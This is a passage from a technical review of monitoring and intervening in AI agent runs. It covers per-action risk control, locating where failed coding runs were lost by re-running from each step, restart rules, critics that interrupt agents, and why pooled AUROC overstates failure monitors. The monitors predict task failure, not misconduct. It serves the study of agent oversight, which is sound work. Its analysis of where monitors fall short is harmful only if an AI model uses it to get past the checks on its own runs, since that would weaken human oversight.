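*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead controls each action separately, for agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each tap, swipe or typed entry before it happens, and the software carries out only those below a calibrated threshold. This can stop a harmful payment before the agent makes it, whereas CROP can only identify the mistake afterwards. The guarantee limits the average share of proposed actions that are both carried out and harmful. If that limit is 1% and an agent proposes 50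 actions per run, as many as half of its runs could still include a harmful one.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives the general rule that if each of K steps fails with probability at most α, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as Kα. The standard remedy is to lower each step's limit to α/K, which keeps the total at or below α. For a 50-step run with a 5% target, that leaves 0.1% per step. Under CROP's calibration rule, a 0.1% target needs at least 999 labelled examples for each step, with no failures among them at the chosen threshold. A system with such strict limits would refer many harmless steps to a person. Good confidence estimates for single steps don't solve the problem either, because errors at different steps can be linked, as in the coin-toss example from Lin and colleagues.

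Li tested a system that first classifies network traffic as normal or as some kind of attack, then identifies the variant of the attack. Each step outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the right one. Both sets contained the right label in 92.7% of cases on average, against a target of 90%. When Li applied a calibrated classifier to traffic from another dataset, its sets never contained the right label, even where the model's single best guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator would at least have noticed that something was wrong.

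The closest equivalent of CROP for agents is the method in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026). It takes a run that has already failed and looks for the decisive error, the earliest one from which the agents can't recover. One version starts at the last step and works backwards, adding up risk scores until the total would pass a calibrated threshold. With an 80% target, the stretch it returns contains the decisive error at least 80% of the time, so the steps before that stretch are free of it at least as often. Like CROP's guarantee, this one covers a prefix, but it applies only to failed runs, so successful runs can't inflate the average.

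On real agent runs, the method keeps very little of the prefix. Feng, Sui and colleagues used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which people had marked the decisive error. At the 80% target, the part before the returned stretch averaged 12% of the run. This was partly because the decisive errors tended to come early, as in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The two scoring methods used for Who&When were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55 on mathematics problems, hardly better than guessing. Another version of the method, which trims steps from the end, narrowed the search more, ruling out about 31% of the run. This helps a person looking for the error, but the remaining stretch always begins at the first step, so going back to its start means restarting the whole run.

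They also tested whether agents could recover by going back to the start of the stretch and trying again with a record of the failed attempt, using school mathematics problems and a better scoring model trained for the task. The agents solved 68% to 77% of the problems, depending on where the errors tended to occur. They solved 67% to 76% when they went back to the single most suspicious step instead, and the differences were within the margin of error. Where errors came early, the agents had to redo 90% of the steps to get the guarantee. The researchers had planted the errors by changing the agents' instructions partway through, and agents may find it easier to recover from a planted error than from one of their own.

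## Re-running from each step to find where a run was lost

Most of the methods in the last section rely on people or models to read the transcript and label where each run went wrong. A more direct approach is to return an agent to an earlier step, let it continue many times, and count how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They found that the step where a run's chances fall most is often not the step where restarting becomes worthwhile, and that readers of the transcript seldom identify either step. The method needs hundreds of extra runs for each run it examines, so it suits diagnosis better than live use.

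### Measuring the chance of success at each step

The prefix value of a step is the chance that the agent will succeed if it continues from there with the steps it has left:

V(t) = chance of success, given the first t steps and B − t steps remaining

where B is the total number of steps allowed. On a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. The drop at step t is V(t−1) − V(t), and all the drops, minus any recoveries, add up to the starting value.

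The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to fix real bugs in Python projects, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each, and an attempt counted as a success if it passed the project's own tests. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Shen and colleagues studied failed runs from the 21 tasks it had solved between two and six times, because a run can't lose its chance of success on a task the agent never solves.

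To return to a step, Shen and colleagues' software starts from a fresh copy of the project and repeats the recorded commands, checking that the outputs and changed files match the originals. This worked for 74% of runs. They dropped the others, most of which printed unpredictable values such as random tokens. The agent then receives the recorded history and continues from there, making new random choices. They ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then added more where the success rate fell sharply.

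### Three points on one curve

They mark three points on each curve:

- The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.
- The point of no return is the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence.
- The restart point is the first step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the remaining steps, is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing.

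In one 58-step run on a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, the three points are far apart:

| Step | Success if the agent continues | Success of a fresh attempt with the steps left | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 75% | 50% | Just before the decisive step (6) |
| 7 | 63% | 50% | The agent adopts a wrong explanation of the bug |
| 17 | 38% | 50% | Restart point |
| 28 | below 15% | 50% | Point of no return |

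After the decisive step, the run was still more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt, so restarting there would have lowered the chance of success. That step caused only a fifth of the total drop in the chance of success. The rest came gradually over the next twenty steps, as the agent pursued its explanation. When Shen and colleagues restarted at step 17, five of eight fresh attempts succeeded. The run was already lost when the agent first edited the code at step 34.

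They call this pattern erosion, and it appears in 30 of the 47 runs. They call the other 17 runs cliffs, because a single step accounts for at least half of the loss. In a run on a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded and none of the 32 from step 6 did, so all three points fall on step 6. At that step the agent ran a harmless file search, but in doing so it turned to the wrong part of the code.

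The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the first edit. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined also went wrong early.

A run can still succeed after its estimated point of no return. Shen and colleagues placed that point at step 76 in one run, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. This contradicts the definition, apparently because their procedure confirmed a low chance of success at one step without requiring it to stay low at every later step. The point also depends on what the operator can do. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to simulated robot arms. Only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. Also allowing a scripted manoeuvre, in which the arm backs away before trying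 again, raised that number to 34.

### When a restart pays

The restart point comes from a simple rule. If R(B − t) is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining steps, then

restart when R(B − t) > V(t)

The chances of success from continuing and from restarting both usually fall as the run goes on. A typical run took the agent about 60 steps, so a fresh attempt that starts after step 50 hardly ever has time to finish. An operator can therefore be sure that a run is lost and still have nothing to gain from restarting it.

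The rule compares restarting now with never restarting, but not with restarting later. In the SymPy run, a fresh attempt had the same 50% chance of success at step 28 as at step 17, so an operator who could see the curve would have done better to let the run continue for those eleven steps in case it recovered.

Shen and colleagues first used recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarts. They compared their three points with fixed rules and with the choices of AI judges, language models asked to read a transcript and identify the first mistake. The last column covers runs chosen at random from the same tasks, including some that would have succeeded.

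| Where the agent restarts | Failed runs restarted | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 of 47 | 0% | 44% |
| Restart point | 30 | 29% | 57% |
| Decisive step | 47 | 26% | 56% |
| Point of no return | 47 | 20% | 53% |
| Step named by GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 32% | 40% |
| Step named by GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 32% | 37% |
| Step named by GPT-5.5 | 36 | 16% | 36% |
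| Step named by o3 | 34 | 12% | 41% |
| Always step 10 | 47 | 37% | 37% |
| Always step 50 | 43 | 2% | 5% |

Restarting from the restart point raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting from the step where a judge saw the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. When Shen and colleagues left out runs that had reached the 100-step limit, restarting from a judge's chosen step had an effect between a 4-point loss and a 1-point gain.

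But the comparison favours the measured points. Shen and colleagues had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a policy based on the curves would leave every successful run alone. They didn't assume this for the judges, and the two GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Among failed runs, the steps those two judges named did slightly better than the restart point, and always restarting at step 10 did best. An operator could expect the 57% only with a separate way of knowing which runs will fail.

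The test with real restarts is better evidence. For each of the 30 runs with a restart point, Shen and colleagues started eight fresh attempts with only the remaining steps. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded. The predicted rate was 45%, and the estimated rate for continuing was 26%. The estimate for continuing includes the chance that the run would have recovered, so this comparison doesn't depend on the assumption about successful runs.

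Thirteen of the 30 restart points were at step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same. They were selected because two estimates of the same success rate differed by chance. Fresh attempts there succeeded 26% of the time, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. At the other 17 points, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. Restarting therefore seems to help considerably when a run's chance of success has really fallen. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Shen and colleagues picked points where continuing looked poor and did not measure its success rate again.

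In the estimate from recorded runs, a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gained only 5 points from using the restart point. It solved about a third of tasks, and rarely did so in few steps, so a fresh attempt helped it less.

### What AI judges find

The four judges named 162 steps in the 47 failed runs. At 66% of these steps, the measured chance of success did not drop. Only seven of the 162 fell on the decisive step or in the short stretch that contained it, and 43 came after the point of no return. In the SymPy run, the two GPT-6 judges named step 7, when it was still too early to restart, and the other two named step 34. In a failed run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, none of the judges found a mistake. On the curve for that run, the decisive step and the restart point were both at step 19, and seven of eight real restarts from there succeeded.

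A software engineer who read 30 of the failed runs did little better. The engineer named a step in 23 of them. Two of those steps were at the decisive drop, and ten came after the point of no return.

Matching the decisive step exactly is a harsh test, though. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their own procedure, the repeats found the same decisive step only 28% of the time, because a run often has several small drops of similar size. The judges look better on a more forgiving measure, the share of a run's total loss that falls within one step of their choice. That share was about 16% for the GPT-6 judges, compared with 4% for a random step.

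Judges also use a different standard from the curve. They were told to find the first thought or action that was wrong given the evidence at the time, whereas the curve compares each step with what the agent usually does. If an agent nearly always misreads a certain file, its chances of success are already low before it opens the file, and they barely change when it makes the mistake. A judge could correctly name that mistake even though it wouldn't show on the curve. The curve is the right guide for deciding whether to restart, since a fresh attempt would probably repeat the mistake, but someone trying to improve the agent may learn more from the judge.

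The judges' instructions came from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Its human annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was, but the best of six AI judges found the same step in 27% of programming runs and 32% of computer-use runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, broadly as the erosion curves would suggest. The labels can still be useful. Scout, a small model trained on them, chose among an agent's finished attempts and raised success on a set of command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. To do this, Scout only has to tell good runs from bad ones, which is easier than finding the step where a run went wrong.

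Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to change one thing and run the agent again. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this by replacing a single step of a failed run and re-running the rest to see whether it then succeeds.

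A re-run can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of an environment whose tools fail at random. Every restored copy looked identical to the original, but when the tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 then behaved differently from the original run because the saved states left out the position of the random-number generator. Copies of the same state all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault. This fault matters more for a claim that one changed step rescued one run than for prefix values, which average over many random continuations.

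### Why an accurate alarm is not enough

An operator who can't measure V(t) may rely on an alarm that predicts failure. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out what restarting after each alarm does to the success rate:

gain = (1 − q) × d × p − q × f × (1 − p)

q is the chance that a run succeeds if left alone, d is the share of failing runs that set off the alarm, f is the false-alarm rate, and p is the chance that the replacement run succeeds with the remaining budget. The first term counts failing runs that a restart rescues, and the second counts runs that would have succeeded but fail after a restart.

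With the same alarm accuracy, restarting runs can help or hurt, depending on how often the replacements succeed. Suppose half of 100 runs would succeed, and an alarm correctly identifies 90% of each group. It stops 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If 80% of replacements succeed, restarting rescues 36 runs and loses one, for a net gain of 35 successes. If 10% succeed, the gains and losses cancel. If none succeed, there are 5 fewer successes than without the alarm.

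Jain and Vedam also collected 194 runs on 19 SymPy issues, and used 130 of them to study restarts within a budget of 30 model calls. On the first seven issues, restarting GPT-5.6 Luna after 16 calls appeared to raise success from 82.86% to 85.14%. The whole gain came from one unfinished attempt at an issue that the other four attempts had solved within nine calls. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls, the same rule cut success by 42.29 points. With GPT-5.6 Luna on twelve further issues, the rule produced no gain and lost the only success among the hardest five.

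For each issue and model, they then tested whether restarting at each of six times was better or worse than continuing. At least one attempt was still running in 103 of these comparisons, and none of the 103 gave a clear answer. This isn't surprising, since there were only five attempts per issue and model and the correction for making many comparisons was strict. An operator would need more data than this to justify a restart rule for a single task.

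A much larger study, *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), also favours continuing. It replayed restart rules on 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents. In 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold, continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting from scratch. The tokens already used count against the budget, so a restart after 20,000 tokens under a limit of 75,000 leaves 55,000 for the new attempt. The rules relied on early signs of trouble, which did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Shen and colleagues instead chose their restart points by directly measuring each run's chances of success.

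### The cost of re-running

Those measurements took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, about 55 of which served only to test the judges. A smaller version used 147 but found the same decisive step in only 16% of simulated repeats, compared with 28% for the full version.

An operator with that much computing power would do better to attempt the task several times. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five attempts will all fail only about 3% of the time. Re-running also requires a test of whether each continuation succeeded, and an operator who has one during live work can stop at the first success.

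For diagnosis, a developer can do the re-runs once and apply the result to later runs. The curves suggest, for instance, that checking this agent's edits would often come too late, because in most runs the chance of success fell most while the agent was still exploring the code. Developers can also use the curves as a benchmark for methods that estimate a run's chances with less compute.

Some late drops are due more to the step limit than to the agent's decisions. Of all the continuations, 31% ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave ten of the runs a full 100 steps from each point, the decisive step moved later in four of them. The method also needs an environment that software can rebuild exactly, so it can't be used on runs that sent messages or changed someone else's system.

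## Failure alarms that are accurate and still do harm

Re-running an agent from every step is too expensive for everyday use, so to catch failing runs, operators usually rely on a monitor, a separate program or model that estimates whether a run will fail as it happens. A monitor can score very well on recorded runs and still lower an agent's success rate once it starts to intervene, because its interventions spoil some runs that would have succeeded. A monitor can also raise its score on the usual accuracy measures by identifying hard tasks, which doesn't help it tell a failing run from a good run at the same task.

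### A critic that interrupts the agent

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, called a critic, to read a run in progress and predict whether it would fail. The critic had a high AUROC of 0.94 on tasks left out of its training.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could interrupt a run up to three times. The tests covered three agents on ALFWorld, GAIA and HotPotQA, a set of questions that take several facts to answer. Each kind of interruption was tested with the critic's raw probabilities and with adjusted ones, so the last column gives the range over four versions.

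| Test | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
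| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version beat the agent working alone, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost between 25 and 35 points. The critic did best on ALFWorld, where the largest gain was 2.8 points, even though its training data contained no ALFWorld runs. Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain only as a sign of direction, because a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

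### When interrupting helps

Suppose an agent attempts each task twice, once alone and once with the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail when the agent works alone. Let r be the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of the successes that it turns into failures. (Jain and Vedam's formula for restarts uses some of the same letters for other things.) Then

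change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic helps if this is above zero, which means that p × r is larger than d − p × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives the condition

p > d / (r + d)

In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. With the critic, 11 of those 58 answers became wrong (d = 19%) and 7 of the other 42 became correct (r = 17%). At those rates, the critic would help only if the agent failed on more than 53% of the questions. The agent failed on 42%, and the critic reduced its correct answers from 58 to 54.

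In a pilot on ALFWorld, the same agent failed 89% of the time. The critic rescued 12% of the failing runs and ruined 56% of the good ones. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the critic should help, and the formula gives

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or a gain of about 4.5 points. (The measured gain was 4.7, and the difference is rounding.) The critic was much more likely to ruin a good run than to rescue a bad one, but there were so few good runs that the rescues outnumbered the losses.

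Both r and d depend on the alarm and on what happens after it, as in Jain and Vedam's formula. A perfect alarm would reduce d to zero, but the gain still could not exceed p × r. Vasudev and colleagues put this limit at 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, depending on the agent. Running each task twice in full and always choosing the better answer would have gained 7 to 11 points, but that requires a perfect judge.

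### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. The operator estimates p, r and d from the results and uses the critic only if p is safely above the threshold. If d is larger than r, the threshold is above one half, and they suggest instead making several complete attempts and choosing among them.

This is sound advice, and a small pilot would have exposed the MiniMax-M2.1 losses. But the formula's close match to the result in the ALFWorld pilot is not evidence that the method predicts anything. If p, r and d all come from the same tasks, the formula only recounts the successes. A pilot needs to predict results on other tasks. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, it got the direction right but overestimated the gain. Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time there, so the pilot's values of r and d would imply a gain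 of about 8 points, but the four versions gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

A pilot also estimates d least precisely when the failure rate is high, which is when a critic is most likely to help. With an 89% failure rate, one pass through 50 tasks leaves only five or six successes to estimate d from. The percentages in the ALFWorld pilot are consistent with 150 runs and 16 successes, 9 of which the critic ruined. With so few successes, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, which puts the threshold between about 73% and 86%.

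Interrupting an agent that usually fails doesn't help if the agent can't make use of the interruption. Qwen-3-8B failed 90% of the time when it had to write a bug fix in one go, without running anything. Warnings made no difference, and undoing its answer lowered success by 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

### How interruptions spoil good runs

One HotPotQA question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at its first step. The critic interrupted, so the agent started searching, and the critic interrupted the search too. The agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

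Vasudev and colleagues traced every loss on HotPotQA to a run in which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps, so they advise against interrupting that early. When they allowed interruptions only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B scored 53% on HotPotQA, about the same as with the critic's best setting but below the 57% it scored alone. On ALFWorld, the same rule eliminated the gain. Most of this evidence of harm comes from very short runs, so the size of the losses may not carry over to an agent that works for fifty steps.

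The timing of the interruptions mattered less than the interruptions themselves. Qwen-3-8B fell to 49% on HotPotQA when interrupted at random moments, compared with 51% when the critic interrupted it equally often. Agents also react differently to interruptions. Using raw probabilities, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 about equally often, 2.5 and 2.8 times per task. GLM-4.7 lost at most 3 points on HotPotQA, while MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 to 29. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation raised Qwen-3-8B from 50% to 54% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1 from 37% to 25%.

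The paper attributes these differences to each agent's r and d, but its combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA don't fit its main results. By those counts, the critic rescued 58 of GLM-4.7's runs and ruined 13, which would be a clear gain, but in the main results GLM-4.7's success on those tests stayed level or fell.

In longer runs, an alarm can be right about an error and still be unnecessary, because the agent would have fixed the error itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs on computer and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. The agents fixed 725 of them unaided, typically within two or three steps. On the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66%. These rates are higher than those in earlier studies of self-correction, probably because the count includes small slips such as typing into the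 wrong field.

An alarm that immediately caught every one of these errors would have interrupted agents 725 times over errors they went on to fix themselves. Duan and colleagues therefore built a predictor that uses the last few steps to estimate whether an agent will fix an error by itself. Its predictions were correct about three quarters of the time. The researchers did not test whether intervening helps with the errors agents don't fix. Waiting also has drawbacks, as some repairs took dozens of steps. Agents that fixed only some of their errors completed 18% of their tasks, compared with 60% for those that fixed all of them.

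Mid-run help can work when it is light. *AgentTether* (2026) gave agents corrections while they retried tasks they had already failed. In the successful retries, most interventions were simple checks that let the agent carry on. The system stepped in an average of 29 times per task in the three banking tasks that mid-run help made worse.

### A high score without looking at the run

The critic's AUROC of 0.94 was measured on 1,372 samples from only 21 tasks. If an agent nearly always fails some of those tasks and nearly always solves others, the critic can score well just by recognising the task.

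*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bugs in Django, a Python web framework. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, succeeding nine times on the first bug and once on the second. A predictor could give every run of the first bug a risk score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9 without looking at any of the runs.

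To calculate the AUROC, compare each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard bug and the success on the easy one, so the failure correctly gets the higher score.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same bug, so the scores tie, and each tie counts as half.
- In one pair, the failure is on the easy bug and the success on the hard one, so the order is wrong.

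That gives (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90. Within either bug, all the pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.50. The score would not help decide whether to stop a particular run.

The first figure is a pooled AUROC, which compares runs across all tasks, and the second is a within-task AUROC. They are related by

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × between-task

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and agent. In the Django example w is 18%, but it shrinks rapidly as tasks are added. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.07%. Even a monitor that improved from guessing to perfection within every task would then raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. If a test has only one run per task, w is zero, as Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out, and the pooled figure contains no comparison between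 attempts at the same task.

Bulut found the same problem in written reasoning. Other researchers had reported that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could predict from the first few tokens of a reasoning trace whether its answer would be right. Bulut rebuilt one of these probes and got an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when attempts at different problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. Mixing easy and hard tasks is misleading here, much as it can be with hazard rates in METR's data.

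### What monitors can tell early in a run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues wanted to find out how much information a monitor gets from the run itself, so they used collections in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times. The table covers 80,036 runs by SWE-agent with three Llama 3 models. The score in the last row is based only on how often the agent failed its other attempts at the task.

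| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Past failure rate, nothing from the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

By pooled AUROC, the last row is easily the best predictor, though it can't separate any two attempts at the same task.

Other monitors did no better early on. The researchers rebuilt Automata, a published monitor that reduces each run to moves between a few states. Their version matched the published pooled score of about 0.80, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.51. They also tested the released version of *EarlyEval* (2026) on runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five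 steps. Early monitors overall scored about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

Some published scores are also too high because researchers often test a monitor at a set fraction of each run, such as a quarter of the way through. Nobody knows where that point is until the run has ended, so the test leaks the run's final length. Automata scored 0.63 at the quarter mark and 0.57 when tested on a similar number of turns with the cut-off fixed in advance.

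Signals improve as a run goes on. Among the Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the rise in the table is not just due to short runs dropping out. Weaker agents' failures are also easier to detect. At ten turns, the AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. Across 17 models in another collection, it ranged from 0.83 for the weakest to below 0.5 for the two strongest. Those 17 values are rough because they are based on only about 1,000 pairs in total, but the trend suggests that early alarms will get harder to build as agents improve.

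Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then estimated how accurate a monitor must be to help. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many of 250 tasks an agent could solve. A simulated monitor with adjustable accuracy could stop a run after five turns, freeing the remaining tokens for other work. It began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. In the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of up to 10 million tokens, but it did with 25 million. These thresholds assume that the operator already chooses tasks sensibly, which probably leaves fewer bad runs to stop when the token budget is small.

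### Learned stopping against random stopping

Srinivasan and colleagues studied 147,002 coding runs and found that continuing nearly always beat a cold restart. They also tested whether a learned monitor is better than chance at choosing which runs to restart. After 20,000 tokens, their learned rule restarted the half of the active runs with the lowest predicted success. A second rule restarted the same number at random. Both had a total limit of 75,000 tokens per task.

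| Agent software and model | Continue | Restart by score | Restart at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The learned rule ranged from 0.66 points worse than random stopping to 1.98 points better. A study that compared it only with random stopping might have reported the first two rows as a success, although the agent solved far fewer tasks under either rule than when left alone.

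Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two rules came from choosing which tasks to restart and how much came from choosing which attempts at a task to restart. In the first row, the choice of tasks accounts for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. The learned rule mostly stopped runs on hard tasks, where the agent was unlikely to succeed anyway. Random stopping also interrupted runs on easy tasks that would have finished within the limit. The choice of attempts never contributed more than about a quarter of a point. Without a token limit, the two rules were within 0.2 points of each other in all four rows.

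This fits the accuracy figures. At 20,000 tokens, the within-task AUROC was about 0.50 in all four settings, even though the agent had already run a test in 88% of the active Qwen3-Coder runs. Training a language model on pairs of good and bad attempts at the same task didn't raise the AUROC. With Qwen3-Coder, it reached 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then only 23% of runs were still going and a replacement would have had little budget left.

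This study and the one by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues share an author and the same 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two separate studies would be. Both tested mostly small or simple monitors on coding tasks. A monitor that waits longer and sees test results may do better. FailFast, a coding monitor that suppresses alarms for the first 20 steps, reportedly saves tokens.

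### What a difficulty score is good for

Knowing how hard a task is still helps before a run starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave an agent 2 million tokens in total for 500 coding tasks. The agent solved 53 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 162 when the software favoured tasks with a high expected success rate per token, using another model's record on the same tasks as a starting guess. A policy that knew the agent's true success rates would have solved 173. In a test with the other model, adding a real monitor to this kind of allocation left the result slightly lower or about the same.

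Much of that gain comes from doing the easy tasks first, which suits an operator with a long list of interchangeable tasks but not one who needs a particular hard bug fixed. The method also used each task's average cost, calculated from the finished runs, which an operator starting fresh would have to estimate. Using another model's success rates can also reduce the number of tasks solved. In the Qwen3-Coder collection, 46 tasks were solved with borrowed rates and 53 with no starting information.

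Difficulty can also guide the choice of agent. On 7,102 tasks that Qwen3.5 attempted with two kinds of agent software, it solved 47% with SWE-agent and 33% with OpenHands. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this 14-point gap is much larger than any gain their learned rule made over random stopping, and they recommend choosing the software and the budget before a run.

Difficulty scores also suit *EarlyEval*'s original purpose of making benchmarks cheaper to run. It stops a run once success or failure looks certain enough and records the predicted result. A correct prediction lowers the cost of the benchmark whether it is based on the task's difficulty or on how the run is going.

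### Predicting whether stepping in will help

Limiting how often alarms go off during good runs makes them safer. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves limits on both false alarms and missed failures for a monitor that checks a run as it unfolds. A limit on false alarms also caps d, since a monitor can only ruin a good run by raising an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an agent that succeeds 58% of the time can lose at most 2.9 percentage points. But such a limit can't raise r, so a harmless monitor may still not help.

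Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that a monitor should not be predicting failure. Two runs can have the same 82% risk of failure even though a stronger model could rescue one and nothing could rescue the other. The operator should hand the first to the stronger model and abandon the second, but no threshold on the risk score can separate them. Adjusting the scores to match true probabilities doesn't help, because it leaves the runs in the same order.

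They tested this on ALFWorld by returning agents to the same point in a run, as Shen and colleagues did with coding agents, and trying each option from there. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. They then trained two otherwise identical monitors on these results, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well handing over would turn out. With success scored as 1 and failure as −1, choices based on the failure monitor scored an average of 0.51 below the best available option, compared with 0.09 below for choices based on the handover monitor.

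In a live test on 300 new tasks, the agent could continue, quit or hand over to GPT-5.4. With an ordinary failure alarm, it handed over 48% of the tasks, and the overall success rate was 37%. With a controller trained on the effects of handing over, it handed over 35%, and the success rate was 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

This is the best evidence here that a monitor can improve an agent's results, but it comes from small, older agents in a text game, with a much stronger model available to take over. The gain was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was to have the same model check its own answer. Training requires an environment that researchers can replay. In the live test, the controller's average score was only 0.03 above what the agent would have earned by quitting every task at the start.

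## Stopping a coding agent early and reusing its edits

A cold restart discards sound work along with the mistakes, so false alarms waste good work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to keep some of it. A monitor called FailFast stops a coding agent that seems likely to fail, and RestartSmart then starts a new run and offers it the old run's edits. With the agent Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, while cold restarts after the same alarms reached 66.8%. Most of the advantage came from good runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. The method used 43.8% more tokens than running the agent once.

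### How FailFast learns to predict failure

Wang and colleagues ran the agent 11 times on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems in Python projects. They used the runs on 350 issues to train the monitor and kept 100 issues for testing, with five runs on each.

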